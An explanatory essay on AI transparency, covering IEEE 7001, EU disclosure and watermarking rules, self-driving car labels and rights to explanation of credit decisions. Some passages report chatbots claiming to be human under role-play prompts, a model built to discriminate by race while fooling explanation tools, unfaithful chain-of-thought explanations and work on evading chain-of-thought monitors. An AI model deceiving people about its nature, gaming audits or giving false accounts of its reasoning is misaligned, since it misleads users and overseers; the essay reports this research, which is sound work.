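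If the taxi brakes sharply for a plastic bag and a cyclist runs into the back of it, the cyclist gets no information from the taxi except the sign on its roof. Investigators can establish what the cameras recorded, when the software decided to stop and when the brakes came on, but not why the software treated the bag as an obstacle. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the same problem with the simple event data recorders in driverless cars, which showed what went wrong but not why.

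A specification for the same taxi would probably set different levels. Winfield and colleagues expect safety-critical systems to generally need higher levels, and it is hard to see how a company could justify less than level 4 for investigators when its cars drive at speed among strangers. The company can compare the specified and assessed levels to see what it needs to fix.

### Whether the explanation is true

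The taxi's scores also mean that a passenger can ask why the car stopped, but investigators cannot check the car's answer against the log, which contains no reasons.

The standard's definition requires information to be truthful, but its levels include no separate check that an explanation matches the system's real reasons. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) adds one. It rates the reliability of explanations as low or high and records what the developers did to ensure it. The safest approach is to generate explanations from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what the system did and considered. Some developers instead build a second, simpler model to produce the explanations. They need to test whether the stated reasons are the real ones, for example by changing those reasons in a simulated scenario and seeing whether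 the behaviour changes.

This check matters more now than it did in 2021, when the drafters thought answering "why" and "what if" questions was beyond the state of the art in robotics. A robot that runs on a large language model can now answer both fluently, but it is harder to make sure the answers are true.

Winikoff and colleagues find other gaps in how the standard treats explanations. It does not address how well a system works, or questions such as "why did you do this rather than that?", which they think people naturally ask. They present their scoresheet as a complement to IEEE 7001, which covers much besides explanations.

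### Whether anyone understood it

A level records that a feature exists. A robot with a manual that nobody can follow might therefore still get a 1 for users, although a strict assessor could refuse it because information is required to be meaningful to its audience.

Schor and colleagues found that designers had trouble with this. In late 2021 they surveyed 40 people who build such systems, including engineers and product managers, and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one of user levels 1 to 3 in a scenario from the standard's appendices, about either a company that scores loan applicants or a video site that moderates content. Four thought the level was appropriate, eleven thought it was appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven thought it wasn't appropriate.

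One software engineer said he couldn't give a yes-or-no answer about whether he had provided "accessible information", because the text didn't specify who the users were or what they needed to know. A product manager objected that rejected loan applicants need to know how to improve their chances, and that an explanation that leaves this out is just the company justifying itself.

The survey also casts doubt on the order of the levels. Half of the respondents thought level 2 would be difficult to provide, compared with a little over a third for levels 3 and 4. Level 5 was still clearly the hardest.

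The sample was small, recruited largely through the researchers' own networks, and based mostly in France and elsewhere in Europe. Designers' opinions also can't show what users understand, and the standard was never meant to be a design manual. But the engineer's complaint is serious, because the method depends on assessors being able to answer yes or no.

Transparency can also be measured by asking the people who deal with the robot. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a scale for how transparent a robot seems to people, including how explainable and predictable they find it. This comes closer to measuring understanding, but people can wrongly believe they understand a robot. A more direct test would be to have users predict what the robot will do next and count how often they are right.

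### Who sets the level

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. The invented taxi would comply just because of the pages in its app. Winfield and colleagues accept that this is a minimum, and say that claiming compliance without giving the scores would be misleading and that companies should report all of them. A company that scores well for one audience and zero for the other four may still prefer to say only that its system complies.

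Higher levels of transparency are not always better. The drafters warn that explanations can make people over-confident in a system, and that RoboTED's explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. Transparency can also weaken security, since secrecy is often the first line of defence against attackers. The drafters therefore say that an ethical risk assessment should determine the level for each audience, and they recommend the method in BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots.

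This seems right in principle, but the company that makes the system will often carry out the assessment, and it also pays for any extra transparency, which can be expensive. In *Interrogating the Black Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou (who also worked on the standard) and Nieves (2021) note that nearly every AI technique needs its own method of transparency. They think varying the level by audience gets around such obstacles but doesn't solve the technical problem or directly address the cost. A company whose neural network is hard to explain therefore has a motive to conclude that a low level is enough. The scores would mean more if someone else set the target, such as a regulator or a hospital that wrote nextVac's five numbers into its purchase contract.

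European regulators have considered using parts of the standard. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, compared the draft standard with the proposed AI Act for the European Commission. They thought the standard's guidance on logging decisions and internal events was valuable, and recommended that the EU's standards bodies explore using it. They were more doubtful about the highest levels, some of which might depend on experimental methods. The Act's rules on human oversight did not strictly require those levels.

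Researchers continue to cite the standard. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) includes it in a review of standards for trustworthy systems, and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper on software agents that explain their choices, also cites it. But a brief search found no published assessment of a real system against it since 2022, though companies may have made some privately. The drafters had also hoped for follow-on standards for particular fields, such as driverless cars and healthcare, but IEEE lists no active projects from the working group.

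## Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

The simplest form of disclosure is a notice that a chatbot is artificial or that a car is driving itself. IEEE 7001 requires roughly this at its lowest level for bystanders. A notice does not explain how the system works, but people who mistake a chatbot for a human have no reason to ask how it works.

### Who must tell whom in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required notices telling people that they are dealing with a machine. It contains four duties, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret in detail. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the article differently.

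| What people encounter | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system that interacts with them, such as a chatbot | Provider | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious; authorised use against crime, except in services where the public reports crimes |
| Synthetic audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark it so that software can detect its origin | Standard editing; minor changes; authorised use against crime |
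| Systems that infer emotions, or sort people into categories, from biometric data | Deployer | Tell people that the system is operating | Lawful use against crime |
| Deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Label the content so that people notice | Authorised use against crime; text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

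Each person must receive the notice no later than their first interaction with the system or first exposure to the content, so RoboTED's single announcement when it activates would probably not be enough.

One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, AI companions and systems that talk to children. It also warns that people stop paying attention to notices that appear too often. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or displaying a banner saying that services on the website use AI.

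A provider can skip the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with a machine. The Commission would limit this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website doesn't, because people may know that chatbots exist and still not recognise the one they are talking to.

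Software agents that book tables or negotiate contracts have to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Knowing whom the agent acts for matters more if something goes wrong, because a restaurant with a false booking needs somebody to complain to. A provider often can't predict whom an agent will contact, so the Commission wants agents to identify themselves whenever they are reasonably likely to interact with a human.

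Article 50 leaves some large gaps. If an employee uses AI to draft a reply, then properly reviews and sends it, nobody has to tell the customer about the AI. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it, and the platform that spreads it has no duty under the article either. The Commission, however, stretches the definition of a deepfake. The Act's definition covers content resembling "existing" people, places or events, and the Commission's guidelines extend this to ones that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented person would count. This fits the aim of preventing deception, but it is a generous reading of "existing", and a company facing a fine might well challenge it.

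### Whether a chatbot discloses when someone asks

The guidelines also require providers to ensure that a system discloses that it is a machine whenever someone asks. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, tested whether conversational systems did this. Most of the team work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and they published their results in March, before the EU duty began.

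The researchers tested six models in text: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Hume's EVI, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3 Next. They also tested GPT-4o and EVI by voice. They worded the question in 20 ways, such as "Are you a human?", and combined each wording with 35 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before a user arrives. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 text queries per model. The voice tests used six synthetic voices, which raised the total to 42,000 queries per model.

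The system prompts fell into four groups, and the results for text got steadily worse:

- Told to be a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. EVI did so much less often.
- Told to play a person, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most models fell below 50%.
- Told also to stay in character under any circumstances, they disclosed even less.
- Told never to say that they were AI, all six fell below 1.5%.

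In some failed cases the model claimed to be human, and one called itself "just a regular guy". In others the model only gave an evasive answer, which also counted as a failure.

The researchers then began the prompt with an instruction to always disclose, but disclosure under the hostile prompts stayed below 25%. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI's results were mixed.

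These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The tests were also in English and consisted of a single question and answer, whereas a suspicious user would probably ask again. But the role-play result is still a problem, because a company that gives its customer service bot a name and a personality could unknowingly stop it from answering honestly.

Gausen and colleagues want developers to train disclosure into the model itself, because a fraudster can leave out an on-screen label. They also want the model to disclose only when asked, so that it doesn't interrupt people who enjoy role-play. They acknowledge that this doesn't protect the victims of a good fraud, who never think to ask. The EU's rule covers both people who ask and people who don't, by requiring a notice at the start and an honest answer later. But criminals will ignore the rule, so it still matters that models resist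 hostile prompts.

### How content marking works

A viewer can't ask a picture whether a machine made it, and may see it far from the website that produced it. Article 50 therefore requires providers to mark synthetic content in a form that software can read, and to give people a way of detecting the mark. Most companies are likely to follow the method in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary code that independent experts wrote and the Commission has approved as adequate.

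The code generally requires two layers of marking, because no single technique is reliable enough. The first is metadata, a record attached to the file showing that AI made or altered the content. The provider signs it digitally so that a detector can tell if someone has tampered with it. But a screenshot doesn't preserve the metadata. The second layer is a watermark, a pattern in the picture or sound itself that people can't perceive. It should survive cropping, compression and even printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible.

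Plain text is harder to mark because it can't carry metadata. It gets only a watermark, which a provider creates by subtly influencing the choice of words. The code requires this for passages of more than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Because text watermarks are less reliable, providers may restrict the detector to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators, so an ordinary reader may be unable to check a suspicious article.

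For pictures, audio and video that the public may see, the detector has to be publicly available and generally free. At present, a detector may recognise only one company's marks, so someone checking a photograph might have to try several. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier, for instance through a shared detector or a readable marker in the content that identifies the right one.

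The grace period for older generators ended on 2 December and never covered chatbot notices or deepfake labels. Content made before August needs no mark, but an older text on a matter of public interest still needs a label if it is first published now.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section on marking, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The others can comply in their own way but should expect more questions from the authorities.

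Even if every signatory keeps its promises, a detector can give good evidence that a picture is synthetic but poor evidence that it isn't. An unmarked picture may be a real photograph, or it may come from an older generator or an uncooperative provider, or someone may have removed the mark. A mark also doesn't show whether the content is true, since an AI-generated diagram can be accurate and a genuine photograph can have a false caption. Bontcheva and colleagues say that the visible labels are meant to tell people about origin, not trustworthiness.

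### Lamps and names for cars

Article 50 of the AI Act does little for road users, because the Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle law. A notice under vehicle law can be meant for the person who buys or drives the car, or for the people around it.

Britain has started by regulating what buyers are told. On 7 July 2026 the government laid regulations before Parliament that reserve certain words for vehicles officially listed or authorised as able to drive themselves. *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, gives the protected terms, which include "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous", "automated" and "drive itself". From 7 January 2027, a company that uses one of them to market any other vehicle to the British public will break the law. It can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because the phrase describes one feature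 and doesn't suggest that the car drives itself.

"Autopilot" is not on the list of restricted terms, but the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes it an offence to mislead people into thinking that an unauthorised vehicle can safely and legally drive itself, whatever words the seller uses. This wider offence matters more in the long run because sellers can always invent new terms.

Pedestrians see only the car, so accurate system names don't help them. One proposal is an external marker lamp that lights up when the automated system is driving. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had allowed it to use turquoise lamps. There is still no settled international rule. UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a status report from the UN body that oversees vehicle regulations, listed marker lamps as unfinished work in June.

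A lamp that shows when a car is driving itself would help pedestrians, who often look at the driver before crossing and may take a nod as permission. If the car is driving itself, a nod from the person behind the wheel doesn't mean the car will stop. With a lamp, a police officer would also know why that person is reading, and a witness could report who or what was driving before a crash. More basically, bystanders have no say in whether they encounter self-driving cars, so companies should at least let them know when they do.

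The main argument against telling people is that they may take advantage of the machine. Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) uses game theory to show why. Pedestrians hesitate to step in front of a human driver, who might be drunk or distracted. If they know that a car will always stop, they can walk out whenever they like, and traffic slows down. Experiments also suggest that people feel less obliged to be fair to machines. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues had people play economic games with human or AI partners. The players expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a human, but they cooperated with it less.

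Some people do more than cut in front of self-driving cars. Simon Romero reported in The New York Times in 2018 that residents of Chandler, Arizona, had thrown rocks at Waymo's test vans and slashed their tyres. A lamp that identifies a car as self-driving might provoke similar attacks on privately owned cars with families inside.

These objections seem weaker on closer inspection. Waymo's vans were easy to recognise without a lamp, as most driverless taxis are, so leaving it off would mainly protect cars that look ordinary. A pedestrian who misjudges a car also risks being hit, not just losing a little money as in an economic game. Some of what Millard-Ball describes is pedestrians getting priority, which a city may want. If real trials showed that drivers cut dangerously close to marked cars, regulators would have a serious reason to do without lamps. But concealment has a drawback, because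 it protects the car by keeping everyone else from knowing that it is driverless.

### What a notice does to trust

Companies have a commercial reason to dislike disclosure notices. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, ran a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received a sales call from either a chatbot or a human. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who had been told were curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and empathetic.

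Disclosing later in the call reduced the effect, but Article 50 requires the notice by the start of the interaction.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, that compared trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI with trust in those that didn't. Such disclosure is closer to labelling a text than to identifying a chatbot. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. Investors' trust in a company fell by 18% when it disclosed AI in its advertising, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%.

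The loss of trust persisted when the researchers reworded the disclosure or presented it as mandatory. It was smaller among participants who liked technology, but didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to people feeling that using AI was not quite a legitimate way to do the job. However, trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. Hiding AI use therefore preserves trust only if it goes undetected, and content marking should make detection more likely.

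Some loss of trust may be intended, since the European Commission wants notices to prevent overreliance and help people calibrate their trust. The fall in sales isn't obviously bad either. The customers may have decided that they didn't need the product, or that they preferred to buy from a person, and they are entitled to that preference even if the bot is competent.

But a fall in trust can also be a mistake. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Bots that passed as human were better than humans at getting their partners to cooperate. This advantage vanished when people knew they were playing a bot, and didn't return even after they had seen the bot behave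 well. Telling people left them worse off because it triggered a prejudice that their experience with the bot should have corrected.

A notice distinguishes machines from humans but not good machines from bad ones, so it tends to lower trust in good and bad machines alike. If notices calibrated trust, it would fall a lot for an unreliable chatbot and hardly at all for a reliable one. To test for this, researchers would have to vary both the notice and the quality of the system, then check whether people relied more on the better system. The sales experiment and Schilke and Reimann's results can't settle the question because they mainly measure how far trust or purchases fell, not how far they should have fallen.

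Deception is a poor way to keep customers' trust. A company that hides its chatbot relies on customers believing something it knows to be false, and they lose the chance to decide for themselves whether to trust the chatbot. If the chatbot is as good as a skilled salesperson, the company can publish evidence of that alongside a notice that customers are dealing with a machine.

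## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

People turned down by a machine usually want to know why, and whether they can do anything about it. The law on this is most developed in lending. Suppose Anna applies online for a loan from a bank in the EU. The bank buys her credit score from an agency, finds it too low and refuses her within seconds.

### What the bank and the agency owe her

Anna's main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. If a company is going to make certain automated decisions about her, Articles 13 and 14 require it to tell her without being asked. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. Article 13 applies to data she supplied, and Article 14 to data from elsewhere. Article 15 lets her request the same information later, together with her data,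 so she would use this article after a refusal.

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits, in principle, decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person gives explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

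Anna's first difficulty is finding out who made the decision. A German woman known as OQ had this problem after a lender refused her a loan. The credit agency SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions. If that were right, the agency would owe her no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

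The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. It held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case met that test because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor.

This protects Anna well if her bank follows the score mechanically. Her protection is less clear if the bank also looks at her savings and her history as a customer, because the agency's duties then depend on how the bank uses the score, which Anna can't see and the agency may not know.

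### What counts as an explanation

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in the preamble, which isn't binding, but not in Article 22. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2016) argued the sceptical side in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the matter in favour of a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a bad risk. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had broken the GDPR by not explaining the assessment properly. The agency sent her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had already done enough.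 CK went back to court, and that court asked the CJEU what the agency had to provide.

The CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15. It reasoned that the right to contest a decision is worth little to people who don't know the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, even if its model is complicated.

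A court-appointed expert in Vienna wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the agency had calculated in the six months before and after hers. But the CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

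The CJEU also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain a decision simply because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret. The company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, but the CJEU held that a country can't fix the outcome in advance.

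The company no longer decides for itself what is too secret to explain. But Anna still has to bring a complaint before anybody else looks at the material, and she may never see all of it. Few people would persist as long as CK, who was still seeking an explanation over a €10 phone contract more than five years after winning in the Austrian court.

### If a human signs the refusal

Suppose instead that a loan officer reads Anna's score, thinks about her case and refuses her a loan. The decision may then not be solely automated, in which case she can't rely on the GDPR's right to an explanation.

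In some of these cases, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, here the bank, when it makes a significant decision based on the output of a high-risk system. Anna has this right only if she considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the research project AlgoSoc argues that it matters only where the GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't apply.

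Anna probably can't use Article 86 yet. The 2026 amendments didn't postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August. But they did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, those rules apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. The most natural reading is that there is no high-risk system for Anna to ask about until then, though a court could disagree.

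It is also unclear how much the bank would have to say. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that an explanation should equip people to spot breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, and complain to an authority. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to say why promptly if they think they owe no explanation.

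The link to complaints makes sense, since the CJEU derived the GDPR right in the same way. But "the main elements of the decision" is a narrow phrase for this purpose. A bank could truthfully tell Anna which facts counted against her without saying anything about how the developer tested the system. An authority that can demand the technical file is much better placed than she is to find biased data.

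### The same applicant in Britain

If Anna lived in Leeds, the bank would have more freedom to automate her refusal. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. The rules generally let a company automate significant decisions if it provides safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

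Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describing the change as a move to a "right of challenge with safeguards". The four safeguards require the company to give Anna information about the decision and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

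These resemble the EU safeguards, so Anna might notice little difference unless she objects to automation itself. In the EU she can argue that the bank had no right to leave the decision to a machine, and the bank must show that an exception applies. In Britain she would mostly have to argue that the safeguards were inadequate.

The British statute also defines a "solely automated" decision as one taken without meaningful human involvement, so an employee who clicks "confirm" on every refusal wouldn't change Anna's rights. How much the company must tell her is less settled. British courts may take account of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but don't have to follow it, and the ICO's guidance was still a draft under consultation in March 2026.

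The EU may loosen its own rule, Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR alongside amendments to the AI Act. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the GDPR changes would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The GDPR proposals were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

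### Three explanations of one score

An explanation of a score can describe the system's general logic, the weight of each factor in the individual case, or a change that would have led to a different result. The last kind is called a counterfactual.

Suppose the agency calculates Anna's score from three facts, and the bank accepts anyone with at least 50 points.

| Factor | Rule | Anna | Her points | Average applicant's points | Difference |
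|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 20 points per €1,000 | €2,200 | 44 | 50 | −6 |
| Time at current address | 3 points per year, up to 10 years | 2 years | 6 | 15 | −9 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | Minus 15 points each | 1 | −15 | −3 | −12 |
| Total | | | 35 | 62 | −27 |

A lender giving a general account of the logic would say, "We award points for income and for time at the same address, and deduct points for missed payments." Anna can't tell from this why she failed, but she can question the criteria. She might ask why a lender cares how long she has lived in her flat, and whether this puts recent immigrants at a disadvantage.

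The weights show that the missed payment lowered her score the most, by 12 points compared with the average applicant. If she has never missed a payment, she now knows which record to challenge. Correcting it would bring her score to exactly 50 points, and the bank would have to accept her under its own rule. Lenders in the United States must similarly give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

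The weight of each factor depends on the comparison, though. Suppose the agency compared Anna with a typical successful applicant, who earns €3,500, has lived at the same address for five years and has missed no payments. Her income would now account for 26 of the points she lacks and her missed payment for only 15. Both explanations are correct, but they point her to different problems. In machine-learning models, the effect of one factor can also depend on the others. Methods such as the widely used SHAP deal with this by averaging a factor's effect over many combinations of the other factors.

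The counterfactual would be, "With an income of €2,950, you would have been accepted." This is the easiest explanation to act on, if Anna can find a better-paid job. It also reveals little about the formula, which suits the agency. But she would also have passed with no missed payment, or after seven years at her address. If the bank mentions only income, she may spend a year looking for better pay when a letter disputing a false record of a missed payment would have been enough.

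A single counterfactual chosen by the company probably shouldn't be enough of an explanation, since it needn't reveal all the data that affected the decision. This is a weakness in the CJEU's suggestion that information about how different data would change the result might be enough. Anna can partly protect herself by also asking for her data under Article 15, a separate right that the judges pointed out. She could then find the missed payment even if the explanation left it out.

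### Explanations that sound right and are wrong

All three of Anna's explanations are true because they come straight from the formula. In CK's case, the agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent indicated that her credit was very good, yet the phone company had refused her as a bad risk. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information was false, and the CJEU held that, if the two results did differ, the agency had to explain why.

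CK could see that something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the result. A false explanation that fits the result is much harder to catch, and a company can produce one without meaning to. If a bank asks a chatbot to write its refusal letters, the chatbot may give plausible reasons for a decision that another program made on different grounds.

Explanations can also be made misleading deliberately. Some explanation methods work by slightly altering a case many times and measuring how the model's output changes. These altered cases often look artificial. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) used this to build a program that judged real people by race but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an artificial case. The explanations then often showed the harmless factor as the main one. An authority that relied on them could have cleared a system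 that discriminated by race.

Language models raise the same problem in a new form, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. Researchers test whether it does by asking a model the same question with and without a hint about the answer. If the hint changes the answer, the written reasoning ought to mention the hint.

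An AI model's explanation of its answer often leaves out something that influenced it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity wasn't the reason for the omission.

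*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network computed the approximate size of the sum while another computed the last digit. The model's answer was correct, but when it was asked how it had reached that answer, its explanation described carrying the one, as taught in school, which was not the method it had used.

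These models are old by now, and the rates may not hold for current ones. How informative written reasoning is also depends on the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models have difficulty hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps. But a model can refuse a loan without writing out any steps and supply the reasons afterwards.

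So a well-written explanation gives Anna only weak evidence of what happened. The kind of test Winikoff and colleagues suggest would give better evidence. In her case, it would involve changing the missed payment in her file and seeing whether the result changes. She can't do this herself, but the bank or an authority can, if someone has kept the right version of the system and its logs.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

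Anna can ask for a human to review her case. Suppose the loan officer reviewing it sees the score of 35 with an explanation beside it. Experiments give only limited support for the hope that the explanation will help the officer notice that something is wrong with the missed payment.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Giving people explanations made no significant difference. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) also found that adding explanations to the AI's prediction didn't improve people's decisions.

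An average can hide the cases that matter most here, those in which the machine is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested such cases by asking 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems from written cases and X-rays. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a normal AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the model had used, reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but this improvement could easily be chance. Some of the highlights were on parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians.

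A simpler model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do. But they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

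Explanations from language models can make over-reliance worse. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

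*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on the other side. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. When checking was still laborious, people tended not to do it.

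Differences in how easily an explanation can be checked probably account for much of the disagreement between these studies. A loan officer has nothing to check in the statement "missed payments lowered this score", but can verify "missed payment, €40, phone company, 3 March" with one call. However, none of these experiments involved loan officers reviewing real refusals, and an officer with a heavy caseload might not make the call.

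### Whether machines face a double standard

Loan officers can't fully explain their own decisions either. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to pick the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. Sometimes the experimenters secretly handed a participant the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps and readily gave reasons for choices they hadn't made.

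In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that we should not hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than people, whose thinking is also opaque. We ask a judge for reasons that we can assess and dispute, not for an account of their neurons, and on this view we should ask the same of machines. Demanding more could lead a bank to replace an accurate system with human officers who are less accurate and no easier to understand.

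Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that some situations justify holding algorithms to a higher standard than people. One reason for doing so is scale. A prejudiced loan officer affects the customers of one branch, whereas a faulty score can affect Anna's applications at every bank that buys it. Another is that machines are easier to test. The agency can rerun Anna's case many times with small changes, but nobody can make an officer forget her and decide again. If a faithful explanation is easy to produce, humans' inability to provide one is a poor reason to go without it.

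Using a model that can be explained may also reduce accuracy less than critics fear. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that for data that fit into a table, like Anna's, simple models often predict about as well as opaque ones. With a simple model, the bank could explain its decisions exactly and wouldn't need a second program to estimate the reasons. This is much harder to do with images or free text.

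The CJEU's standard is closer to Zerilli and colleagues' position than it may look. The judges asked for an intelligible account of how the company used CK's data, not for the algorithm. They arguably went further by requiring the company to explain the principles "actually applied", since we rarely check whether a human's stated reasons were the real ones.

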